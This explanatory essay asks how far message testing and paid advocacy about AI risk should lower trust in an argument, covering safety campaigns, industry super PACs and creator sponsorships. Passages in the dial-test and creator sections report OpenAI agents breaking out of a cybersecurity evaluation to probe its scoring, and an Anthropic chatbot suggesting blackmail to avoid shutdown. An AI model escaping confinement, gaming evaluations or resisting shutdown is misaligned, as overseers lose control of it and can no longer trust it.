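# Message testing and paid advocacy on AI risk: how far should they lower trust in an argument?

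## What is the argument for discounting campaign messages about AI?

Organized groups compete to shape public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI). Some warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want governments to restrict it. Others oppose regulation, often arguing that it would slow useful technology or give China an advantage. AI companies campaign on their own behalf. All of these groups test messages on sample audiences and pay to spread the ones they choose. Their opponents cite this as a reason to distrust what they say. The reasoning is that an audience learns less about the world from a message chosen because it persuades than from one chosen because it is accurate.

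### Terms and a measure

*Message testing* means measuring how sample audiences respond to several versions of a message in order to choose among them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how to talk to the public about AI, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and to children had the highest potential to mobilize people. Existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, did worst in every demographic group. Each of these themes is a *frame*, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. A campaigner can truthfully argue for the same law under a jobs frame, an extinction frame or a frame about competition with China.

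An *optimized message* is one that a campaigner chose or rewrote because it scored well on persuasion, attention or willingness to act. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report from the opinion research firm Engagious, contains a small example. After the first round of tests, the firm replaced one argument with "AI is dehumanizing." The new line scored much better, slightly more so with liberals than with conservatives, although nothing about AI had changed between the rounds.

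An *interested party* is a speaker who gains if the audience accepts a conclusion, whether or not it is true. A company may gain sales or lighter rules, and a non-profit may gain donations or influence. Interested parties can still be sincere or right. The *discount* is how much less an argument should move belief because of how someone chose it or who paid for it.

To decide how much to discount an argument, we first need to measure how far it should move belief without the discount. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a parent thinks it as likely as not that an AI tutor slows down children's reading, and then comes across a study that reports slower reading. The parent would come across such a study 80 percent of the time if the tutor slows reading, and 20 percent of the time, through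 chance or bad method, if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Multiplying the parent's starting odds of 1 to 1 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent.

Now suppose the study reaches the parent in an advertisement from a group that wants schools to ban the tutor. The group looks for alarming studies, so the parent would probably see one either way, say 90 percent of the time if the tutor does harm and 60 percent of the time if it does not. The ratio drops to 1.5, and the parent should end up at 60 percent. The same study should now raise the parent's estimate by 10 percentage points instead of 30, a discount of 20 points. These figures are invented, and the size of the discount depends on the 90 and 60 percent, which represent how hard the group searched and how much it had to search through.

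### Weiss-Blatt's "AI Panic Campaign"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote a book on the backlash against technology companies, made an early version of the charge against AI safety groups. She published it in October 2023 as "The AI Panic Campaign", a two-part post in her newsletter, *AI Panic*. According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy*, she argued that groups such as Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory ran surveys to find out which narratives best convinced people that AI would cause human extinction. The groups then tailored their wording to age, gender and politics. For instance, "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats. In her account, the groups first exaggerated the threat in the media and then asked governments to act on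 it, with proposals such as a ban on training AI systems above a set amount of computing power. She said their next target was the AI Safety Summit that the British government was about to hold.

Nobody disputes that the testing took place. Campaign for AI Safety announced it in its newsletter, where its founder, Nik Samoylov, wrote that he was working on a handbook for communicating existential risk and invited readers to submit narratives for testing. The same newsletter gave the campaign's bank balance as $2,073.24. Samoylov ran a market research company, and his first appeal for volunteers, *Campaign for AI Safety*, listed only himself and his wife as members. So the charge was accurate about the method, at least for this group, but the word "campaign" may suggest more money and people than the group had.

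Campaign for AI Safety (2023) replied within days that Weiss-Blatt had made her exposé by "cherry-picking screenshots" from its website to fit "a contrived narrative". This complaint, like hers, was about selection.

Weiss-Blatt later turned from message testing to funding. In her year-end review for Techdirt, *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, she wrote that groups concerned with existential risk from AI had received half a billion dollars since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, a movement that encourages donors to use data and reason to do the most good they can. By her figures, Open Philanthropy supplied over 90 percent of the funds of the Center for AI Safety, which organized a widely reported 2023 statement on extinction risk. She wrote that a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" was behind the public alarm. Her review the following year,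 Techdirt's *2024*, described the movement as top-down and funded by a few billionaires rather than grassroots.

### Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the same charge on X. He wrote that public distrust of AI was manufactured, blamed a network of wealthy effective altruists that he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and pointed to Weiss-Blatt's research. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Weiss-Blatt's total had by then passed $1 billion. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States, and he attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

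An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that technology and science had drastically improved human well-being and that much of the organization's work was about furthering them. The spokesperson added that AI had enormous potential but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. The spokesperson thus addressed the accusation that the organization spreads gloom, but did not say how much of its money went into persuading the public.

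Matthew Adelstein, a college student with a well-read blog on effective altruism, disputed the argument itself. He said the hundreds of organizations on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language but do not necessarily coordinate, and he called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister". He also said most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which the billionaires don't talk about. And he argued that some rich people taking a risk seriously is no reason to dismiss it, when AI developers themselves see a few-percent chance of extinction. That figure now looks low for many of them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found leading researchers putting the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent and sometimes far more.

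Sacks's evidence only weakly supports his conclusion. The billion dollars went into efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, in Roytburg's words, and that includes technical research as well as publicity. The poll's 44-point gap is evidence that donors manufactured American distrust only to the extent that such a gap would be more likely if they had than if they had not. China and the United States differ in their press, their politics and their experience of technology companies, so a large gap would not be surprising even without any donors. Comparing American opinion before and after the big campaigns, or between places that did and did not see them, would test the claim much more directly.

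Adelstein's point about what people fear is better evidence, and it counts against Sacks. If extinction campaigns had produced the distrust, one would expect extinction to be prominent among people's fears, yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that this theme moved people least. Some opposition also clearly began with local concerns. The Miami Herald described a farming couple in Wolcott, Indiana, with no history in politics, who feared for the local aquifers. They set out to unseat three county officials who had backed a data center 300 yards from the couple's home.

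Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, replied to this argument in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (The Batch, 27 March 2026). He wrote that campaigners had noticed the extinction message was failing and were moving to others. He cited a large British message test in which warfare and the environment resonated better than extinction, while job losses and harm to children motivated people to act. If donors who care mainly about extinction now pay for messages about jobs, then public worry about jobs no longer proves that the donors had no effect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI safety groups were also paying to spread their message by sponsoring social media creators. Nobody has shown how much of Americans' distrust of AI these campaigns explain.

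### The same charge against industry

Critics of the AI industry make the same accusation against it. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. When it chose the congressional candidate Alex Bores as the first target of a $100 million pro-AI effort, Bores told Semafor, in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that the super PAC's backers were on a quest for "unbridled control over the American worker". The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives promoted talk of extinction because it served them, and likens them to the heads of tobacco companies.

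Weiss-Blatt traces talk of extinction to donors who want AI restricted, while AlgorithmWatch traces it to companies that want weak rules. Ng also blames companies, but he accuses the big ones of calling AI dangerous to block free, open-source competitors. These accounts differ on motive, and a reader could accept any of them without learning whether AI can cause extinction.

### Three conclusions that the charges run together

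Suppose a campaign advertises that AI could help an amateur build a biological weapon, and a critic shows that the campaign chose this message out of twenty because it frightened people most. The critic might conclude that the claim is false, that the audience is justified in ignoring the argument, or that the argument deserves less weight. People arguing about AI campaigns often move from one of these conclusions to another, but the three need very different support.

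To show that the claim is false, the critic needs evidence about AI and weapons. Rejecting a conclusion merely because of where it came from is what logicians call the genetic fallacy. The advertisement counts against its own claim only if its likelihood ratio is below 1, meaning that the audience would be more likely to see it in a world where AI cannot help the amateur than in a world where it can. This does happen. If a rich campaign searched for years and the best it could find was a weak anecdote, that is a reason to doubt the claim. But the critic has to read the anecdote to know that it is weak, which means judging the argument rather than its sponsor.

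Some critics of AI campaigns accept that AI may still be dangerous. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, object to scare tactics because they "crowd out reasoned deliberation", but add that calling a reaction a technopanic "does not mean that the underlying technologies are harmless". Sacks's charge doesn't address whether the danger is real. Even if donors' money had produced all of Americans' distrust of AI, that would show only that public distrust is poor evidence of danger.

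The critic must show that the likelihood ratio is 1, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter, before the audience may ignore the argument. A ratio of 1 means the campaign would have produced something equally convincing whether or not the claim was true. A campaign comes close to this if it fabricates evidence that its audience can't check. A campaign that has to use checkable facts is more constrained, because the facts it can find depend partly on what is true.

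Dismissals of this kind often rely on the speaker's standing. In an April 2026 post on Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt faulted the documentary *The AI Doc* for setting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on extinction risk, whom she introduced as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". She also complained of false balance, which means treating two sides as equals when the evidence overwhelmingly favors one. Whether that complaint is right depends on the evidence about AI risk, and Yudkowsky's fan fiction has no bearing on it.

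A critic who claims only that the argument deserves less weight has much less to prove. The critic must show that the ratio is smaller than it would have been if the same argument had come from someone with no stake and no test results. Even this needs support, because not every test lowers the ratio. Replacing muddled wording with clear wording doesn't make the underlying fact weaker evidence, but picking the most alarming of twenty facts does if the audience is left to assume that the other nineteen are like it. Ng comes closest to making only this limited claim. He says that he considers an argument's merits and also whether its makers hold a consistent position or are "just promoting whatever concerns they think will sway the public".

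Adelstein's reply to Sacks, that rich believers are no argument against a risk, rebuts the conclusion that the claim is false, but it doesn't show that a paid and tested message deserves full weight. Most of the disagreement is over how much to discount such a message, and Weiss-Blatt, Sacks and AlgorithmWatch don't give a figure. The parent in the tutor example discounted two thirds of the study's effect, but would have discounted only a sixth if the group's search had been less thorough. If an alarming study would have turned up 30 percent of the time with a harmless tutor, instead of 60 percent, the ratio would have been 3 and the parent would have ended at 75 percent.

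## How do AI safety advocates test and pay for their messages?

How much to discount a campaign's message depends partly on how many alternatives the campaign tried and its criteria for choosing among them. AI safety groups have published a lot about both, mostly to help other campaigners. The work is fairly new. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that donors had spent the past decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Trying to convince the general public was a change of strategy.

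After testing a message, a campaigner can change its wording, topic or evidence. Suppose a leaflet warns of "labor displacement" and quotes an economist. Changing the phrase to "layoffs" keeps the claim the same and helps more people understand it. Changing the topic from jobs to children's safety tells readers about a different risk. Replacing the economist's opinion with a company's record of cutting staff gives readers a different, and possibly better, reason to believe the original claim.

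Campaign for AI Safety, the small group that Weiss-Blatt criticized, mostly tested wording. In 2023 it surveyed people about billboards and ran a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia. Samoylov, its founder, said the advertisement needed to mention AI in several places because some listeners would tune in halfway through. Such a change is no reason to trust the advertisement less. The group's tailoring by party is harder to judge, because the phrases it found for Republicans and Democrats, "dangerous AI" and "superintelligent AI", make different claims. The first means that AI does harm, and the second only that it is very capable.

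### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is a joint study by the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The three organizations wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length so that length would not affect the results. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

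The researchers used *MaxDiff* (maximum difference scaling), a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from small sets. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, drawn at random. Suppose the four messages are about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and the respondent picks jobs as most compelling and extinction as least. Jobs then ranks above the other three, and children and inequality both rank above extinction. The two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, all except the one between children and inequality.

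The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as worst from the number of times they picked it as best, then divide by the number of times they saw it. Each message in this test appeared about 3,500 times, so one picked as best 1,400 times and as worst 700 times would score 0.2. Campaigners like MaxDiff because it forces people to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to give nearly everything high marks.

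The theme of jobs ranked above the theme of children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, though the researchers suspected that worries about global security had raised the score. People more often picked the other three themes as least persuasive. Existential risk had the lowest score overall, but its rank varied more between groups than the paper's opening summary suggests. It came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

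This kind of ranking can't show that a message fails, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme must finish last even if all six move people. Everyone in the survey saw messages before answering, so the results can't show whether a message about extinction makes people more willing to act than no message would.

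Three messages are also a small sample for judging a whole theme. One mental health message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the theme's average from zero to well below zero. Three different sentences about extinction might have scored better or worse. Scores varied least among the messages about children, so that result looks more reliable. The jobs result calls for caution, because people in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

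### The strategy behind the jobs and children messages

The three organizations consider extinction a real possibility and think governments will not do enough about it without public pressure. They say the public does not respond to the danger itself because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and find it hard to engage with events unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers took these ideas from other fields and concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that the same mechanisms affect how people respond to AI.

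Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the non-profit Palisade Research, has had a different experience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told a room of video creators that he had practiced his message on strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. When he dropped jargon such as "recursive self-improvement" and told them, "I think we might all die," they usually wanted to hear more. People who chat with strangers in bars are not a representative sample, and holding someone's attention for ten minutes is a different test from outscoring five other themes on a screen.

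*From Catastrophic to Concrete* proposes campaigning on harms that people already recognize and steering the resulting pressure, which it calls "policy demand", toward laws that also cover catastrophic risks. Its main example is public alarm over suicides linked to chatbots. A government that responds to those deaths might require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Those rules would then cover more dangerous systems too. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into environmental policy. They admit that the plan could stall if governments settle for narrow rules, such as age limits on chatbots.

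This is the switch of topic that Andrew Ng objected to, and here people who recommend it are describing it publicly. Ordinarily, when a safety group talks mainly about jobs, a listener can reasonably guess that the group considers job losses the main danger. After a test like this one, the listener can conclude only that jobs scored well, though that doesn't weaken the argument about jobs.

The researchers' advice about evidence is more troubling. They explain that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. They say the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose suicide led to a lawsuit, makes people believe such outcomes are more common than they may be. They then recommend vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". A true story shows that the harm can happen but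 provides almost no evidence of how often it does.

An experiment suggests that this advice works. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI and reported their concern before and after. Every story raised concern, but stories with an identifiable victim raised it more than statistical ones did, apparently because readers found them more vivid. A rate is usually better evidence of the size of a risk than a single case, so a campaigner who follows this result will often replace stronger evidence with weaker.

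The Seismic Foundation also looked for the people easiest to mobilize. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, asking where they stood between pairs of opposing statements on fifteen subjects. Software sorted the respondents into twenty groups with similar answers. The foundation picked out five groups that were inclined to take civic action and were unusually worried about some aspect of AI or unusually exposed to it at work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends starting with two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and fear for their own white-collar jobs. "World Guardians" are older, better off and socially progressive, and worry more about future generations, climate change and AI in warfare. If campaigners speak to each group about what it already fears, both may support the same law after hearing quite different arguments for it.

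### Dial tests with a warning and an incident

In a *dial test*, focus group participants turn a dial up when they like what they are hearing and down when they don't. Researchers plot the average position over time to see at which sentence approval fell, and they can ask participants why in the discussion afterwards. Groups outside the AI safety movement also use the method. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* combined focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults with real-time tests of five policy messages.

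Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarizes two rounds of dial tests, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script followed much the same order as the Seismic strategy but went on to catastrophic risks. It opened with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then warned that people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or that AI might threaten humans on its own. It ended with proposals for regulation. The firm had expected that starting with familiar problems would make the script more credible when it introduced unfamiliar ones.

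In the first round this did not work well enough. To make catastrophe plausible, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, more details emerged about a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a cybersecurity evaluation. Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a plain account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that listeners no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

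Here the firm switched to better evidence. An AI executive's warning is hard to interpret because it could be an honest admission against interest or a way to advertise how powerful the product is. Outsiders can investigate a documented break-in, and one is more likely to happen if AI agents are hard to control than if they are easy to control. Its likelihood ratio is therefore above 1, whoever reports it. The conservatives who were unmoved by the executives' warnings were asking for better proof, and the test led the firm to supply it.

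The incident still falls far short of extinction. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents in August 2026 and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*). This is good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but much weaker evidence that such agents would want to harm people. An audience that hears the break-in described as science fiction come true could easily miss the difference.

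It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the incident, because Engagious made other changes to the script in the second round. It added an acknowledgment that the danger sounded like science fiction and Hollywood, which gave people a familiar reference point, and replaced a line about AI making people "dumber" with the better-scoring "dehumanizing" line. No comparison group heard the new script without the break-in. The summary gives no scores or number of participants and does not name a client.

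Advocates may not have needed the catastrophe argument to win support for their policies. In the first round, participants supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The final list of proposals includes government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass their own safety laws and more say for citizens over data centers. Conservatives preferred the specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently.

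Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" opposition script and found many of its arguments weak. Participants did not believe that AI would bring miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, solve the problem of its own energy use, or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious wrote the safety script and apparently the opposing one too, since the summary mentions no outside author. It rewrote the safety script after a poor first round and does not report revising the other. A company that opposed regulation would have cut the tutor claim and kept whatever scored best. That might have included competition with China, since some conservative men in these groups worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men still favored a binding international agreement.

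### Randomized trials

A randomized trial includes the comparison that the dial tests lacked. Researchers randomly assign participants to read one of several texts, then compare the groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the texts.

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, ran a trial of this kind on AI. It had sought money for the work on the funding website Manifund, in a pitch titled *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Most people tell pollsters that they are concerned about AI, yet few join a group or go to a protest. The lab called this the "mobilization gap" and proposed to find out which harms to emphasize to close it. It would measure both what people said they intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition. It promised to advise at least two major AI advocacy organizations on messaging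 and strategy, and to brief at least five large funders.

The budget for recruiting about 1,600 participants was $13,175, so even a small group can afford to try many versions of a message.

The finished trial, dated March 2026, was larger, with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants stronger AI rules, gives the main results. The lab registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Participants read about harms from AI, and the lab then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored highest on the lab's index, at 100, while job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but the lab could randomly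 assign only the texts, so the people who got angry may already have been more willing to act.

Extinction thus came last in two countries under two different methods, which supports the finding better than either test alone. The winning themes were bound to differ, because the American survey's six themes did not include environmental harm, the clear favorite in Britain. The best theme also depends on what the campaigner wants. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, about a protest in London in February 2026, mentions research by the same lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. A campaigner who wanted to alarm people would therefore talk about weapons, even though the environment would be the better choice for collecting signatures.

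A message that fails with the public can still persuade a group that has time to hear it out. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits ControlAI, a three-person British non-profit, with using the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred members of parliament to publicly support AI safety measures. The legislators who agreed to listen were probably not typical of their colleagues, let alone of voters.

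Willingness to act is also easier to raise than action. In October 2026 the same lab published a sister trial on protest rights with about 3,500 British adults. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) compared five framings with an unrelated text. Three of the five made people more willing to act. Only one, which showed that protest works, increased the share of people who clicked through to a real petition or a tool for writing to their representative, by 2 percentage points.

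Some framing research aims to improve people's understanding as well as move them to act. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is about bias in AI systems, not extinction. The institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, started from the problem that most people had only a vague idea of what AI is. It gave each of 250 people one of five short definitions and asked them the same nine questions before and after. The two best definitions both described AI as identifying patterns in large amounts of data, and one added that it lacks awareness or consciousness. Both improved people's grasp of how AI works and made them less likely to think of it as sentient.

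The institute also tested metaphors in interviews. One compared AI to an amplifier that turns up society's biases, and others compared it to steroids, a credit score and a rigged game. The institute then ran three experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds before answering questions, and others answered the questions without reading one. The institute counted a difference as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. At that threshold, a researcher who tests twenty messages that have no effect on a question should expect about one of them to look effective.

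The definition may be clear, but its phrase "identifying patterns in data" poorly describes agents that break into another company's computers. The experiments ended in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

The FrameWorks Institute's resulting advice is nearly the opposite of Seismic's. FrameWorks recommends that communicators move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harm, and explain how people can design AI openly so that it reduces bias. Seismic found that messages about jobs and children did best when they stressed risk. The two organizations were testing for different things, and each found a message that suited its purpose.

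### Paying creators to spread the message

ControlAI has reached far more people by paying video creators than through its own YouTube channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that all the videos on that channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science program, drew 1.8 million with ControlAI as sponsor. One of the videos made with creators was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You." Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, said there was a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that much of the public now gets its information from creators.

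Payment changes who delivers an argument and how many people hear it, but it need not change the argument's wording, topic or evidence. Viewers trust a science presenter partly because they assume he picks subjects on their merits, and sponsorship makes that assumption unsafe. Green told the newspaper, "I lean toward, 'it's silly to think AI would kill us'", though he added that he takes all the points of view seriously and wants his audience to hear a range of them. A viewer who took the sponsored episode as a sign that Green was worried about extinction would have been wrong, but that has no bearing on whether the facts in the episode were correct.

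The Future of Life Institute, another AI safety non-profit, runs a fund for such work, which it calls a digital media accelerator. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. By comparison, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a pro-safety political group, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

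The Frame Fellowship supports creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 percent of what they post in that time is about AI's effects on society. About a dozen took part in the round that ended in spring 2026, including former climate activists and a woman who had made videos about books. Most were new to AI safety terms. The condition doesn't require any particular conclusion, and a video about automation at work counts as much as one about catastrophe. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose audience is about 70 percent women, posts mainly about how AI affects jobs.

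A quota like this makes the number of voices less informative. If a dozen creators who don't know each other start talking about the dangers of AI, a viewer has some reason to think that something has happened to worry them. But if one program recruited all twelve and set the quota, the viewer mostly learns that the program exists. The creators may be sincere and their arguments sound, but the viewer should not count them as twelve independent judgments.

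Creators also test messages on their own, using view counts to judge them. Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel *Species* covers AI safety and has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video initially did poorly. Spartz told an audience at a Frame Fellowship event that he then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views.

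One video with two titles, shown at different times, is a weak test of the titles, since YouTube might have begun recommending the video for some other reason. Spartz changed only one word, but it shifted the emphasis from the behavior he had first thought worth a video to a more extreme one that he had to search for. Anthropic's paper did include that detail, so he had not made it up. People who watched the video could hear Anthropic's experiment described and judge how much it showed. Many others would have seen only the title and learned only that an AI had something to do with murder.

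## How do AI companies and opponents of regulation campaign?

AI companies and opponents of regulation publish almost none of their message tests. Most of what outsiders know about their campaigns comes from financial filings, archives of political advertisements and a few leaks. AI safety groups appear to test more partly because their reports are public, so published tests alone can't show which side tests more.

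### How a donation becomes an advertisement

In the United States, money for political advertising often passes through two or three organizations, and each must disclose different information. A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. A *501(c)(4)*, named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit that may campaign on issues and does not have to name its donors. It can give money to a super PAC, which then reports the non-profit as the donor.

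Suppose a software company gives $1 million to a non-profit called Citizens for Tomorrow. The non-profit passes the money to a super PAC called Bright Horizon, which buys a video advertisement for a candidate. The advertisement lists only Bright Horizon as its sponsor. A viewer who looks up Bright Horizon in the FEC's records will find Citizens for Tomorrow, but not the software company. If the company had given to the super PAC directly, its name would be in those records.

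Google and Meta also keep public archives of the political advertisements they run, with the sponsor's name and a rough cost. The archives hold only published advertisements, so if a campaign tries twenty versions on focus groups and pays to run one, the other nineteen don't appear.

### Leading the Future

The largest network on the industry side is Leading the Future, the super PAC that chose Alex Bores as its first target. When it launched in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that its backers were OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI.

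*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), an investigation for Bellingcat, traced the money behind the Leading the Future network. According to FEC filings, the network had received $125 million from Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, mainly to other super PACs that buy the advertisements. Think Big, which courts Democratic voters, and American Mission, which courts Republicans, each got $20 million. Another $3 million went to a state committee in Florida, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

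The main donors are easy to find, but it is harder to see who ends up with the money. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had sent over 90 percent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). The Intercept later put the sum at more than $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A super PAC's list of payees would normally show which pollsters and advertising firms it hired, so an arrangement like this can hide message testing.

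Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which runs policy ads. Build American AI planned to spend eight figures on advertising between October 2025 and spring 2026, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). In 2025, the two organizations ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law that would override state AI laws. Build American AI had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of that year and does not have to disclose any other donors.

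This makes one dispute impossible to settle from public records. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told a reporter by text message that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI also denied the claim. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company had given to no super PAC, that Brockman and his wife donated in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct Leading the Future. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. OpenAI admits that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, gave advice when the super PAC was starting up.

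Even the super PAC's disclosures have gaps. Perplexity, an AI search company, is barred from spending on elections because it is a government contractor. It gave $100,000 through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up a super PAC called the American Technology Excellence Project, which supports candidates for state office, and another in California called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The initials of the California group's first four words spell "Meta", but the other group's name doesn't indicate a link to the company.

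### Public First Action

Public First Action wants stronger AI safeguards and works directly against Leading the Future. Two former members of Congress, Chris Stewart and Brad Carson, founded the group as a 501(c)(4). Its best-known donor is also an AI company. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation in February, citing the risks that people will misuse AI and that AI systems will act outside their users' control. It gave another $20 million in July. In a press release that Axios (2026) quoted, the company said it was trying to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate".

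The group funds three super PACs of its own. By Koltai's count, it had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, and $1 million to Public First PAC, which backs both. Public First PAC then sent most of its money to the other two.

At the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so about $60 million came from donors whom the group does not have to name. Transformer, which covers AI policy and is often critical of the industry, urged AI safety groups to name such donors. Leading the Future, a super PAC, is more open about its funding than Public First Action because anyone can look up its main donors.

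Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either of its gifts to influence elections. Many people had assumed otherwise, and Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* questioned whether supporters of safeguards had as much electoral weight as people thought. The gifts may still help the group's election work indirectly. Tax rules forbid a 501(c)(4) to make election work its primary activity, and lawyers have usually taken this to mean that such work must stay under half of the group's spending. A group with $30 million in unrestricted money could therefore spend just under $15 million of it on elections. If a company then gave the group another $30 million for public education only, its total would double to $60 million, and it could spend almost all of the original $30 million on elections.

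Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to Public First PAC, which is free to spend it on elections, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). In April the company formed an ordinary PAC, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported. Employees fund it with up to $5,000 each per year, and it can give directly to candidates of both parties. OpenAI has no such PAC.

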